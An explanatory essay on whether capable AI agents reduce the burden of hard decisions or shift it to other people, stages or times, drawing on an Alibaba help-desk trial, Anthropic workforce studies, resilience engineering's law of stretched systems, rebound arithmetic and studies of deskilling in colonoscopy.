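# Do Capable AI Agents Reduce the Burden of Hard Decisions or Relocate It?

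## What a hard decision is, and what it means to reduce or relocate its burden

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction. Organisations deploy agents partly to relieve people of work, and by the usual measures (replies sent, code written, contracts processed) agents take over a lot of it. It is less clear whether they also relieve people of the difficult judgments in that work. The pessimistic answer from resilience engineering, the study of how complex operations cope with pressure and surprise, is that organisations will use the freed capacity for more ambitious operations, leaving the difficult judgments to fewer, busier people. David Woods of Ohio State University helped to found the field in the early 2000s after several NASA accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, according to the Increment magazine interview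 *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021). Woods (2018) describes the field as the study of how systems build, sustain and lose the capacity to adapt to surprises.

### A help desk before and after

On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, a simple rule-based chatbot used to handle customers' problems first and pass the ones it couldn't resolve to a person. About 38,000 people did this job in 2024. They were remote gig workers whose pay depended mainly on how many chats they closed. They typically handled about three conversations at once and followed decision trees for common situations.

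In August 2024 Alibaba gave 302 of these workers an agent built on a large language model and kept another 345 as a control group. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed the 17 days that followed. The agent took only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the data. A worker supervised each of its conversations, and monitoring software flagged the ones that seemed to be going wrong. In 65% of the agent's 11,069 chats, a worker took over, mostly because the agent couldn't handle the request. Chats taken over for that reason ran about a fifth longer than comparable chats that a person had handled from the start, though customers rated them no worse.

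However, the workers with the agent also did better on the non-standard chats, which the agent never handled. They switched away from those conversations less often, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale. Alibaba had not changed how it routed chats, and the number of conversations each worker had open did not rise, so the workers kept the attention the agent freed and spent it where judgment was needed. The relief was real but small, since these shares imply that the agent finished only about 2% of chats alone. The trial was too short to show what managers do with spare attention once they know about it, and an agent from 2024 is a weak guide to those of late 2026.

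### What makes a decision hard

A hard decision is a choice that a rule or routine does not settle, because the facts are uncertain, the goals conflict, or an error would be serious and hard to reverse. A help desk could face all three. A buyer insists that a parcel never came, but the courier's record shows a delivery. A refund would satisfy the buyer at the expense of a small seller who did nothing wrong. Closing an account for suspected fraud may cut off somebody's income for weeks before anyone can correct the mistake. These features often occur together.

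A hard decision is different from long work and can take only ten seconds. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) covers the staff of the AI company that makes the Claude models, where agents are widely used. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights the first paper's estimates of how long people would need just to read what their agents write in a week: 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more hours than a week has. These estimates measure the amount of text. Most of it may call for no judgment, while a single line may force a choice about whether to release a product.

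Skilled people work with an ease that hides the difficulty of the decisions they make, which Woods (2019) calls the law of fluency. Anyone who estimates the number of hard decisions from activity logs will therefore tend to undercount them, and may give an agent work that only looked routine.

Tedious work is different again, and removing it has a drawback. *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports psychologists' view that the brain needs mindless tasks to recover. If they are right, an agent that takes only the dull work leaves people with the same number of hard decisions and takes away their chance to recover between them.

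### Burden, reduction and relocation

Burden is the number of hard decisions a person must make, weighted by their difficulty, the time available and the blame for errors. Blame is the easiest of these weights to overlook. *From Tool to Agent*, a 2026 interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, describes automated underwriting systems that decide on their own whether to approve a customer, while staff still have to explain the decision to that customer. Counting only the decisions staff make would wrongly suggest that the systems had removed the whole burden.

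AI agents reduce the burden of hard decisions if the total burden falls, counting decisions wherever and whenever they arise. They relocate it if hard decisions move to other people, another stage of the work or another time without a matching fall in the total.

The most familiar shift is to other people. Suppose a purchasing department installs an agent that sends incomplete requests back to the engineers who filed them. The department's own figures improve, but the engineers now have to weigh supplier terms that purchasing staff used to weigh. In *The Last Human Gate*, a paper on automating corporate review procedures, Canale (2026) concludes that removing a routine reviewer and adding equivalent effort elsewhere "moves the work rather than reducing it". An analyst at the consultancy Gartner similarly complained to the trade publication CX Dive that badly designed customer-service tools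 "filter complexity towards the agents instead of eliminating it", where "the agents" are human staff.

Decisions can also move to another stage of the work while staying with the same people. *Work Agents* (2026) suggests that assessment, integration or human decisions may become the limiting stage as agents get better at execution. This already seems to be happening at Anthropic. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in staff sessions with Claude, and that the share of sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. It is unclear how general this is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds clear evidence of a move towards specification, checking and oversight in experiments, but barely any in labour-market data.

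A shift to a later time is harder to see because it looks like a reduction at first. In some Taobao chats, the monitoring software called in a person only after it had detected frustration, which tended to be late in the conversation. Those chats ran at least 40% longer than comparable ones that a person had handled throughout. Customers also came back with the same problem more often (by 6 percentage points), and ratings were 0.93 points lower. The worker was spared the early part of the conversation but got a worse problem at the end. Something similar may be happening over years. At Anthropic, junior people fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Fewer people would then have the experience to make the hard decisions of the 2030s.

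### A simple account

A short formula keeps these possibilities apart:

Human hard decisions per person = V × h × (1 − c) / N

V is the number of cases in a day, h the share of them that is hard, c the share of hard cases that the agent settles acceptably, and N the number of people who decide the rest. c excludes hard cases that the agent closes badly, because these tend to come back as complaints or repairs, or else do harm that nobody traces.

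Suppose ten people in an office handle 1,000 cases a day, of which 10% are hard. Without an agent, each person makes 10 hard decisions a day, for a total of 100. If an agent settles half the hard cases, each person makes 5. If management then cuts the staff to four, each makes 12.5. If management also doubles the number of cases, each of the four makes 25, and the human total is back at 100.

Checking the agent's work creates further decisions, and these need a term of their own:

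Human hard decisions per person = (V × h × (1 − c) + K) / N

K is the number of hard decisions that checking creates in a day. Suppose the agent handles all the routine cases and half of the hard ones, closing 950 of the 1,000. Overseers, the people responsible for checking, approving or correcting what it does, review one in five closed cases, and in one in ten of those they face a hard decision about whether to overturn the result. K is then 19, or 38 once the number of cases doubles.

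| Situation | Cases a day | People | Human hard decisions, without checking | Each, without checking | Each, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent settles half the hard cases | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Staff cut to four | 1,000 | 4 | 50 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Cases double as well | 2,000 | 4 | 100 | 25 | 34.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the checking term, K, can be large in practice. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. People who used AI as an aid within their ordinary way of working became 24.3% more efficient, while those who handed the work over to be automated became 17.7% slower, largely because they spent time verifying and debugging. Agents have improved a great deal since, and K should shrink as people find good reason to check less. But K also shrinks when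 people check less without good reason, and the reduction in burden that the formula then shows may not last.

The third row of the table shows both a reduction and a relocation. The agent took over 50 of the 100 decisions, which halved the human total. But the four people who remain used to make 40 decisions and now make all 50 that are left, because the staff cut moved 10 onto them. They will be right to report that their job has got worse, even though someone who looks only at the total will also be right to report success.

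The last row is similarly ambiguous. Human effort per case has halved and twice as many customers get an answer, which is a real benefit. Canale deliberately holds the volume of work fixed to isolate the technology's effect, a sensible choice for judging a tool. But the burden on the people in the office depends on the total effort at the volume that actually arrives.

Counting every hard decision as one is the formula's main simplification. An agent will usually settle the easier hard cases, so the half that it leaves behind carries more than half of the burden. Canale works this out in hours. Human work after automation is the sum of exceptions (the cases that the system passes to a person), review of ordinary cases, rework and upkeep:

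L = λ × (q × hE + (1 − q) × hR + hW) + B

Here λ is the number of cases, q the share that become exceptions, hE the hours each exception takes, hR the hours of review on each ordinary case, hW the extra hours of rework per case and B the recurring upkeep. If 20% of cases become exceptions, and these already took twice as long as the average case before automation, people keep 40% of the original work. If each exception also takes 50% longer than it used to, because the person has to reconstruct what the system did, the exceptions alone take 60% of the original hours. Canale starts from the work of 140 full-time staff and holds the division of cases between people and software constant. Depending on the assumptions about effort, review and upkeep, the human work afterwards ranges from 44 to 169 full-time staff. These calculations are illustrative, but they show that knowing the share of cases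 an agent handles is not enough to determine whether the human work fell.

### The argument in numbered premises

The pessimistic prediction is easier to test as a chain of claims, each with an observation that would count against it.

1. AI agents add capacity. The evidence against this would be an organisation that counted all human time per accepted case, checking and repair included, and found no fall. The 2025 slowdown from verification was such a finding on a small scale. The more recent evidence from Anthropic points the other way: Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

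2. Organisations spend the added capacity on more ambitious operations. Resilience engineers call the general form of this claim the law of stretched systems. It would be in trouble if volume, speed and scope stayed level for a year or more after an agent arrived, and the staff kept the spare time. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants reported that 151 of 455 AI-assisted tasks would have been infeasible without AI. Those tasks are new work, not relief from old work, although they came from only 27 of the 56 participants.

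3. The remaining cases, those that people still handle after automation has taken its share, are harder. Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for this in 1983, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) repeats it for software agents: operators keep the rare and difficult cases and lose the routine practice that would help with them. There is a trap here. Once an agent removes 900 routine cases, the average remaining case is harder even though nobody has gained a single hard decision. A consultant's remark to CX Dive that some service staff now get "edge case after edge case" may describe no more than that. The premise adds to the burden only if the hard cases themselves become heavier, through lost practice, lost context or lost rest. If raters who did not know the dates scored hard cases from before and after, and found no difference in difficulty or in error rates, that would count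 against it.

4. Fewer people, with less time, decide them. A steady number of decision-makers per hard case, with no fall in the time they have for each, would be evidence against it. Current reports are mixed. In a survey of customer-service leaders, Gartner (2026) found that 31% had made or were planning frontline layoffs because of AI, and that 63% were shrinking their frontline staff gradually through attrition. Interviewees at the 58 companies in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic itself tripled in size in a year, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, and human attention still became its bottleneck. People can run short of time without any cut in staff.

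5. Agents cannot take the hard decisions themselves, either because they lack the ability or because nobody will authorise them. A high and stable value of c would count against this, provided that someone measured it on hard cases alone and judged it by outcomes. In January 2026 an Anthropic economist told Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude struggled most on the most complex tasks. Models have moved on quickly since then. In *Atria Dawn*, people chose the final goal in 95% of the tasks they thought infeasible without AI, but that is a record of who decided, and says little about who could have.

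6. Therefore the burden moves instead of falling. To refute this, an organisation would have to trace hard decisions across departments, stages and time, weight them, and find a lower total at the volume of work it actually handles.

The conclusion depends most on the fifth premise. In the example office, the number of cases has doubled and the staff has fallen from ten people to four. Leaving checking aside, an agent that settles 80% of the hard cases leaves each person with 10 a day, the same as before. An agent that settles 90% leaves each person with 5. Management would then have to double the cases again, to 4,000 a day, before each person was back to 10 hard cases a day.

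## Whether organisations use up the capacity that automation adds

Whether management would double the cases again depends on the second premise, that organisations use added capacity for more ambitious operations. Resilience engineers support this premise with the law of stretched systems, which says that organisations run every system at its capacity and use any improvement to demand more output, speed or complexity. The evidence supports the weaker claim that organisations often use part of what automation saves to demand more, and sometimes use all of it. In controlled studies of AI tools, however, workers have kept at least some of the time they saved.

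### From a remark to a law

The law goes back to a remark by Larry Hirschhorn of the Wharton Center for Applied Research in Philadelphia. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) quotes him as saying that "every system always operates at its capacity" and that as soon as some new technology improves it, "we stretch it". *A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook and Woods, 1998) lists him among the participants in a workshop on patient safety held in Chicago in December 1997.

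The wording has varied since then. Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, warned only that when organisations under pressure make changes, the benefits "may be consumed" as productivity instead of making the system more resilient. Woods (2002) was more definite in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, writing that any improvement "will be exploited to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity", where tempo is the rate at which events arrive and demand a response. According to the summary of a 2025 podcast interview with Woods, Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, leaders rarely use a new capability to lower the workload or create a buffer. This milder claim is much easier to defend than one about "every system".

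Woods quotes a history of the 1991 Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and A. R. Wagner. They wrote that much of the equipment was designed to ease the operators' burden, reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but that commanders, almost without exception, used it to demand more of the operators. In their view, effective leaders exploit every advance to the limit, so this was not bad management. Woods removes the military references from the passage and argues that it could just as well have come from a study of healthcare or air traffic control.

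Cordesman (1994), in *The Gulf War*, drew on official US histories and databases, tours of the battlefield, and interviews with officials and commanders from four countries. These sources give a broad basis for judging how the coalition fought, but they don't measure workload. War is also an extreme case, because an army can nearly always find another target, nobody caps the hours, and a quick victory may justify strain that no office could keep up for years. Rochlin and Demchak (1991), in *Lessons of the Gulf War*, argued that the technology worked because its support systems ran with almost no limit on time or resources. If they are right, stretching the forces at the front depended on spare capacity in the support systems behind them.

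### The substitution myth

Woods argues that giving a machine a bigger role changes how people work together and what each of them is responsible for. It also gives everyone involved new capabilities to use for their own goals. Managers who buy automation to relieve their staff usually expect the machine to take over a task and leave everything else the same, a belief Woods calls the substitution myth.

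Keyhole gallbladder surgery, which Cook and Woods describe, is a good example. The surgeon works through a few small incisions and watches video from a tiny camera, instead of opening the abdomen. The technique is better for most patients, who have less pain and go home sooner. But as it spread, injuries to the bile duct became more common and more severe. Surgeons also faced a new decision. When they could not make out the anatomy on the screen, they had to choose between switching to open surgery, which would deprive the patient of the benefits of the keyhole method, and carrying on at the risk of a catastrophic cut. Cynthia Dominguez and her colleagues showed a video of a difficult operation to 20 surgeons and trainees, and found that this was a hard trade-off with no simple rule to settle it.

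Cook and Woods also report experiments with software that helped laboratory technicians identify antibodies in blood. Teams did significantly better when the technician solved the problem and the computer criticised the solution than when they swapped roles, although the computer had the same knowledge both times. In similar studies the gap was as large as 30%. The gap probably arose because technicians tended to follow the computer's line of thought even when its first assessment was poor. Software from the 1990s doesn't show how well an agent would do the task today, but this tendency is still relevant because it concerns how people behave.

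Some of the extra work is invisible to whoever calculates the savings. Anaesthetists in one hospital used computerised pumps to control drugs during heart surgery. One anaesthetist would assemble the pumps early in the day and run them into a garbage pail for several minutes to make sure they worked before the patient arrived. A purchasing department comparing the new pumps with the old ones would not have known to count those minutes. Woods observes that such workarounds hide a system's complexity from its designers, and that reviewers tend to blame human error after a failure.

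Automation changes the rest of the work, which is a reason to distrust forecasts of relief. But those changes could leave people with more slack than anyone forecast, or less, so the myth can be false without the law being true. For the law to hold, some pressure must use up the slack.

### How operations drift towards accidents

Cook, an anaesthetist, and Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, describe such a pressure. In their model, a hospital or any other hazardous operation is a point that moves inside three boundaries. If the point crosses the first, the organisation runs out of money, and if it crosses the second, the staff have more work than they can do. The third is the accident boundary, beyond which performance is unacceptably poor.

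Pressure to save money pushes the operation away from the first boundary, and pressure to save effort pushes it away from the second. Both push it towards the accident boundary. Counter-pressure is hard to sustain, especially while things seem to be going well, because nobody knows exactly where that boundary lies until an accident happens.

Organisations therefore keep a safety margin. Staff treat a line short of the accident boundary as the limit, and when they notice that they have crossed it, they call it a near miss and hurry back. But most crossings do no harm, and each harmless one makes it easier to believe that the line was too cautious. During a long spell without accidents, the line drifts towards the boundary, until people routinely work in what used to be the danger zone. A painful and well-publicised accident moves the line back.

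Cook and Rasmussen apply this to computers in hospitals. Enthusiasts expected information technology to push the accident boundary further away, making the same work safer. If the margin also drifts outwards, the hospital may lose the added safety.

An organisation becomes harder to manage when it runs out of buffers, which Cook and Rasmussen call "going solid". The phrase is nuclear power slang. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, but its behaviour changes suddenly once water fills it completely. Hospitals normally have some slack between departments. If intensive care is full, a new patient can wait in the recovery room or the emergency department. When every unit is full, the patient has nowhere else to wait, and a small delay in one department can stop work in another.

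At one large American hospital, a nurse called the recovery room near the end of a routine operation to say that patient A was on the way, but the recovery room was full. Patient B was there only because intensive care had no bed. Patient C was in the bed B needed, but was well enough for an ordinary ward. Patient D had the ward bed C needed and was ready to go home, but the operating room was held up because he was waiting for a relative to collect him.

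The hospital stayed like this for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators paired each patient coming out of surgery with one about to be discharged, and senior managers took part in moment-to-moment decisions about beds and when to start operations. Elsewhere, Cook and Rasmussen report, staff cancelled an operation after anaesthetising the patient, because another patient due to leave intensive care had got worse and needed to stay. It had become routine to begin surgery expecting that a bed would come free, which is an example of a drifting margin.

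Going solid also makes a larger share of cases hard. Discharging a patient is usually routine, but in a full hospital it means judging which patient could best do without their current care. Some staff protect themselves by saying that an empty bed is still being cleaned, which keeps the hospital full for everyone else. In the example office, when cases doubled to 2,000, the agent settled half of the hard ones and left 100 for people. If the crowding also raised the share of hard cases from 10% to 15%, people would have 150.

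Cook and Rasmussen illustrate their model with cases, and acknowledge that there was little research in the area and no good way to measure going solid. They also describe exceptions, called high-reliability organisations, which keep their margins relatively fixed and have an accurate, shared idea of how close they are to the edge. Regulators watch most of these organisations, such as US airlines and nuclear plants. The drift is therefore not inevitable, but preventing it costs money that a hospital might prefer to spend on treating more patients.

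### How much more work it takes to cancel the saving

Economists have a name for something very similar. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using for more things. The rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels. Applied to people's time:

Human time = cases × minutes per case

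Rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

Suppose an office's staff spend 12 minutes on each of 1,000 cases, or 200 hours in total, and an agent halves the time per case. If the number of cases stays the same, the office saves 100 hours. The table shows what happens if the number of cases grows. The last column assumes that 10% of cases are hard and that the agent saves time on routine work but settles none of the hard cases.

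| Situation | Cases | Minutes per case | Human hours | Rebound | Human hard decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1,000 | 12 | 200 | – | 100 |
| Same cases | 1,000 | 6 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Partial rebound | 1,500 | 6 | 150 | 50% | 150 |
| Full rebound | 2,000 | 6 | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| More than full | 2,500 | 6 | 250 | 150% | 250 |

If an agent halves the staff time each case takes, total time rises only if the number of cases more than doubles. If it cuts the time by 90%, cases have to grow tenfold before people are as busy as they were. Lower prices alone will rarely bring in that many. Suppose that staff time is half the cost of a case and that customers pay exactly what the case costs. Halving the time then makes a case 25% cheaper. To double the number of cases, each 1% cut in price would have to bring in about 2.4% more of them, and few services have customers that sensitive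 to price. But plenty of work has no price, and a hospital with a long waiting list or a software team with years of postponed ideas could double its volume by taking on work that is already waiting.

The last column is less reassuring, because with a partial rebound people work 50 fewer hours than before but make 50 more hard decisions. Even if the number of cases stays the same, each hour of work contains twice as many hard decisions, because the routine work between them has gone. The pessimistic argument therefore needs only a modest rebound, which is enough to raise the burden unless the agent also takes enough of the hard cases. At 1,500 cases, it would have to settle a third of the hard ones to keep the human total at 100.

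### What happened in offices that adopted AI

The most widely discussed recent evidence for the law comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley. In the opening of their Harvard Business Review article, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026), they report that AI tools "didn’t reduce work, they consistently intensified it". They studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025 (Willison, 2026). They spent two days a week on site and interviewed staff in engineering, product, design and operations (Isarta, *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*). Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas business school that they conducted more than 40 interviews.

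Ye described three forms of intensification. People took on work that a colleague would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. Work spread into lunch breaks and evenings because sending a prompt took hardly any effort. People also kept several tasks going at once, and some ran multiple agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. They talked about momentum while working this way, but some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole.

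Often nobody had asked the workers to do this. Woods attributes the stretching to pressure for performance and efficiency, but here much of it came from the workers' own enthusiasm. Ye expects the pressure to follow as managers get used to the higher output and extra effort becomes the standard. That is plausible, but it is more of a warning than a result.

The study cannot show that the total burden rose. It covers one company, in an industry unusually keen on AI, and has no comparison group. The research was still in progress when Ranganathan and Ye published. If a designer starts writing code that an engineer used to write, the designer is busier, but the engineer may have less to do. More than 40 interviews and months of observation provide good evidence of how work intensifies but only weak evidence of the size of the increase.

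ActivTrak has data on a much larger group, 164,000 workers. It compared their computer activity before and after they started using AI, and found that time in email and messaging more than doubled, while time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%. ActivTrak sells software that monitors how employees spend their time, so it benefits when employers worry about this. Its logs record activity rather than hard decisions. The workers also weren't assigned to AI at random. Someone who has just been promoted or joined a busy project may start using AI and sending more email in the same month, and a doubling is so large that something besides AI probably contributed.

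Controlled studies have found more favourable results for AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, in which randomly chosen employees got access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used Copilot spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks that people did. Microsoft makes Copilot and employs some of the researchers, so a vendor has an interest here too, but random assignment rules out the promotion problem. The Taobao trial also found that workers kept the attention an agent freed, and trials of AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, have found some time savings.

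*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) is harder to interpret. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers and linked the answers to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average but had no significant effect on recorded hours. Most employees have contracts that fix their hours, so the records would look the same whether employers had absorbed the saving, as believers in the law could argue, or people had worked at an easier pace.

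The controlled studies are poorly suited to testing the law's prediction that organisations will use up the added capacity. When only a few employees in a department get a tool, the manager has little reason to raise the department's targets or cut its staff. The tools studied also did much less than the agents of late 2026. A proper test would give agents to whole departments, chosen at random, and follow those departments for more than a year, including at least one round of budgets and targets. Until someone runs that test, the fairest reading is that AI saves people time at first, and that how much they keep depends on what the organisation does once it notices the savings.

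### Whether the law can fail

The law of stretched systems risks being true by definition. If a team has free time every Friday, the law's defenders can answer that the team needs the slack for bad weeks, so it was at capacity all along. Woods calls the ability to stretch on such occasions graceful extensibility. He also remarks that his laws of cognitive work "appear optional", since designers can ignore them and suffer the consequences. That makes sense for design advice, but the law of stretched systems is a prediction about what organisations will do, so it must be possible for them to do otherwise.

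The rebound calculation makes the law testable. Before introducing an agent, an organisation can record its cases and the human time each one takes, and choose a period such as a year. It can then check whether the rebound reaches 100% in that period. Parts of the law already look doubtful. Woods wrote that exploitation follows "as soon as" there is some improvement, but six months of Copilot use produced no sign of it. Organisations may still use up the gain over several years.

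The law's supporters have also drawn heavily on wars, accidents and overcrowded hospitals. Safety researchers are rarely called in to study workplaces where the workload has eased. Ye's account partly answers the concern that these cases are unrepresentative, because she and Ranganathan started without a fixed view on whether AI adds to work and found the pattern in an ordinary company. But that is only one company, and a surprising result is more likely to attract attention than a dull one. A better defence is that overload does the most damage in places like hospitals and control rooms, so the law would be worth knowing even if it held only there.

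Limited demand is a more serious problem for the law. A payroll office for 800 employees issues 800 payslips a month, and faster software will not increase that number. Some demand that looks fixed turns out to include a backlog, or the office may start running checks that nobody had time for before. But many organisations will eventually run out of useful work to add. A manager may then cut staff until those who remain are as busy as before. Resilience engineers might count this as stretching too, since the smaller office is again at capacity. It is clearer to say that the second premise has failed, and that any harm to the remaining staff comes from the fourth, that fewer people decide with less time. An organisation that could neither find more work nor cut staff would have to let people keep the slack.

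Capping working hours prevents the evening prompts that Ye saw and gives people time to recover. But the Gulf War passage was about intensity as much as duration, and a cap doesn't limit how many decisions a manager fits into each hour. In the office in the table, staff who go home on time every day would still face twice as many hard decisions an hour as they did before the office adopted the agent.

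## Whether the decisions left to people get harder

Making twice as many hard decisions an hour would tire anyone, even if each were no harder than before. The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that the decisions also get harder. Automation leaves people with a tougher mix of cases, but that alone doesn't add to anyone's burden. Aviation offers better evidence for the premise, because cockpit automation has created new difficulties. The evidence is mixed on the popular and plausible idea that people lose the skill to handle the remaining cases.

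### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic version of the premise concerns process industries such as chemicals, where control-room operators keep a continuous process steady. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, begins with designers, who may consider these operators unreliable and inefficient and so automate every task they know how to specify. This leaves the operator with what Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks", since nobody chose them to suit a person or to fit together.

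The operator must also monitor the automation and take over if it fails. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace the human watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The company bought the automation because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator can't check each of its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

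Taking over is a bigger problem, because it requires skills that monitoring doesn't exercise. An experienced operator moves the process to a new target level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and keeps correcting. After long monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

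An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. In manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual, even though automation has left them with less. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

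Some evidence supports this reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots to think.

Bainbridge's most quoted claim is that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts. People who repeat it often merge three effects. The first is selection, in which automation removes easy cases and so raises the share of hard ones without making any of them harder. The second is loss of practice and context, which makes the same case harder for the person deciding it. The third is new difficulty, because automation can cause problems that nobody had before.

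### Ninety easy cases and ten hard ones

Suppose an insurance clerk handles 90 easy claims at 4 minutes each and 10 hard ones at 12 minutes each in an eight-hour day. An agent then takes over all the easy claims.

| Situation | Easy claims | Hard claims | Hours on hard claims | Average time between hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 90 | 10 | 2 | 36 minutes of easy work |
| Agent takes the easy claims | 0 | 10 | 2 | 36 minutes free |
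| Clerk adds one colleague's hard claims | 0 | 20 | 4 | 12 minutes free |
| Clerk adds three colleagues' hard claims | 0 | 40 | 8 | None |

When the agent takes over the easy claims, the share of the clerk's claims that are hard rises from 10% to 100%, but the clerk still makes the same ten hard decisions and now has six free hours. This selection harms the clerk only if the employer fills those hours with more hard claims. In the last row, the clerk has no time to recover, and the fortieth claim of the day is probably harder to judge well than it would have been at nine in the morning.

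Six hours of easy, near-identical claims can dull a person's attention as well as rest it, and the person may then miss a hard claim that looks like all the others. The Taobao trial supports this objection to treating easy claims as rest, because its workers handled non-standard chats better. But those workers had kept the attention the agent freed, so they were closer to the second row of the table than to the last.

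Selection also distorts performance figures. If the clerk gets 1% of easy claims and 10% of hard ones wrong, they make 1.9 errors in 100 claims before the agent is introduced, and 1 error in the 10 left to them afterwards. Their error rate has risen from 1.9% to 10%, although they make fewer mistakes and are just as skilled. A manager could easily mistake this for a loss of skill. Doctors who arbitrate in breast screening could be misjudged in the same way, because they see only the scans that the first readers disagreed on or flagged.

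Bainbridge called the tasks left to people "arbitrary", whereas the example assumes they are the hard cases. Some tasks stay with people because automating them would cost more than it is worth, or because the public wants a human in charge. With AI agents, much of the remaining work is answering requests for permission to continue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve one such request after another, and quote a complaint that this makes the work "stultifying". In such a job the third premise is mostly false, because the work has become duller, not harder. The remaining difficulty is spotting the rare request that should be refused, which approval fatigue makes people more likely to miss.

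### Evidence that people lose skill

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for lost skill because it has a well-established measure of performance, the adenoma detection rate. A doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Newer equipment includes AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software takes over part of the search, but it is not an AI agent because the doctor still makes every decision.

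In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the software off in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

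A heavier workload is a serious rival explanation for the study's result. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take patients from the waiting list. Their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software on. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

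With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. Reliance on the software could explain that pattern, but so could a heavier schedule or a different mix of patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. These are small numbers, but they show no sign that the doctors were missing more of these growths.

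van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, proposed a kinder reading called skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on a tool to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. The letter argues that this is unsafe only if hospitals let the skills needed without AI disappear. That may be a sensible way to manage the change, but it doesn't explain the Polish result well, because exposing more of the bowel should help doctors find more adenomas. In a reply printed beside the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and not to settle the matter.

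Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested the hypothesis differently, in a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

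| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

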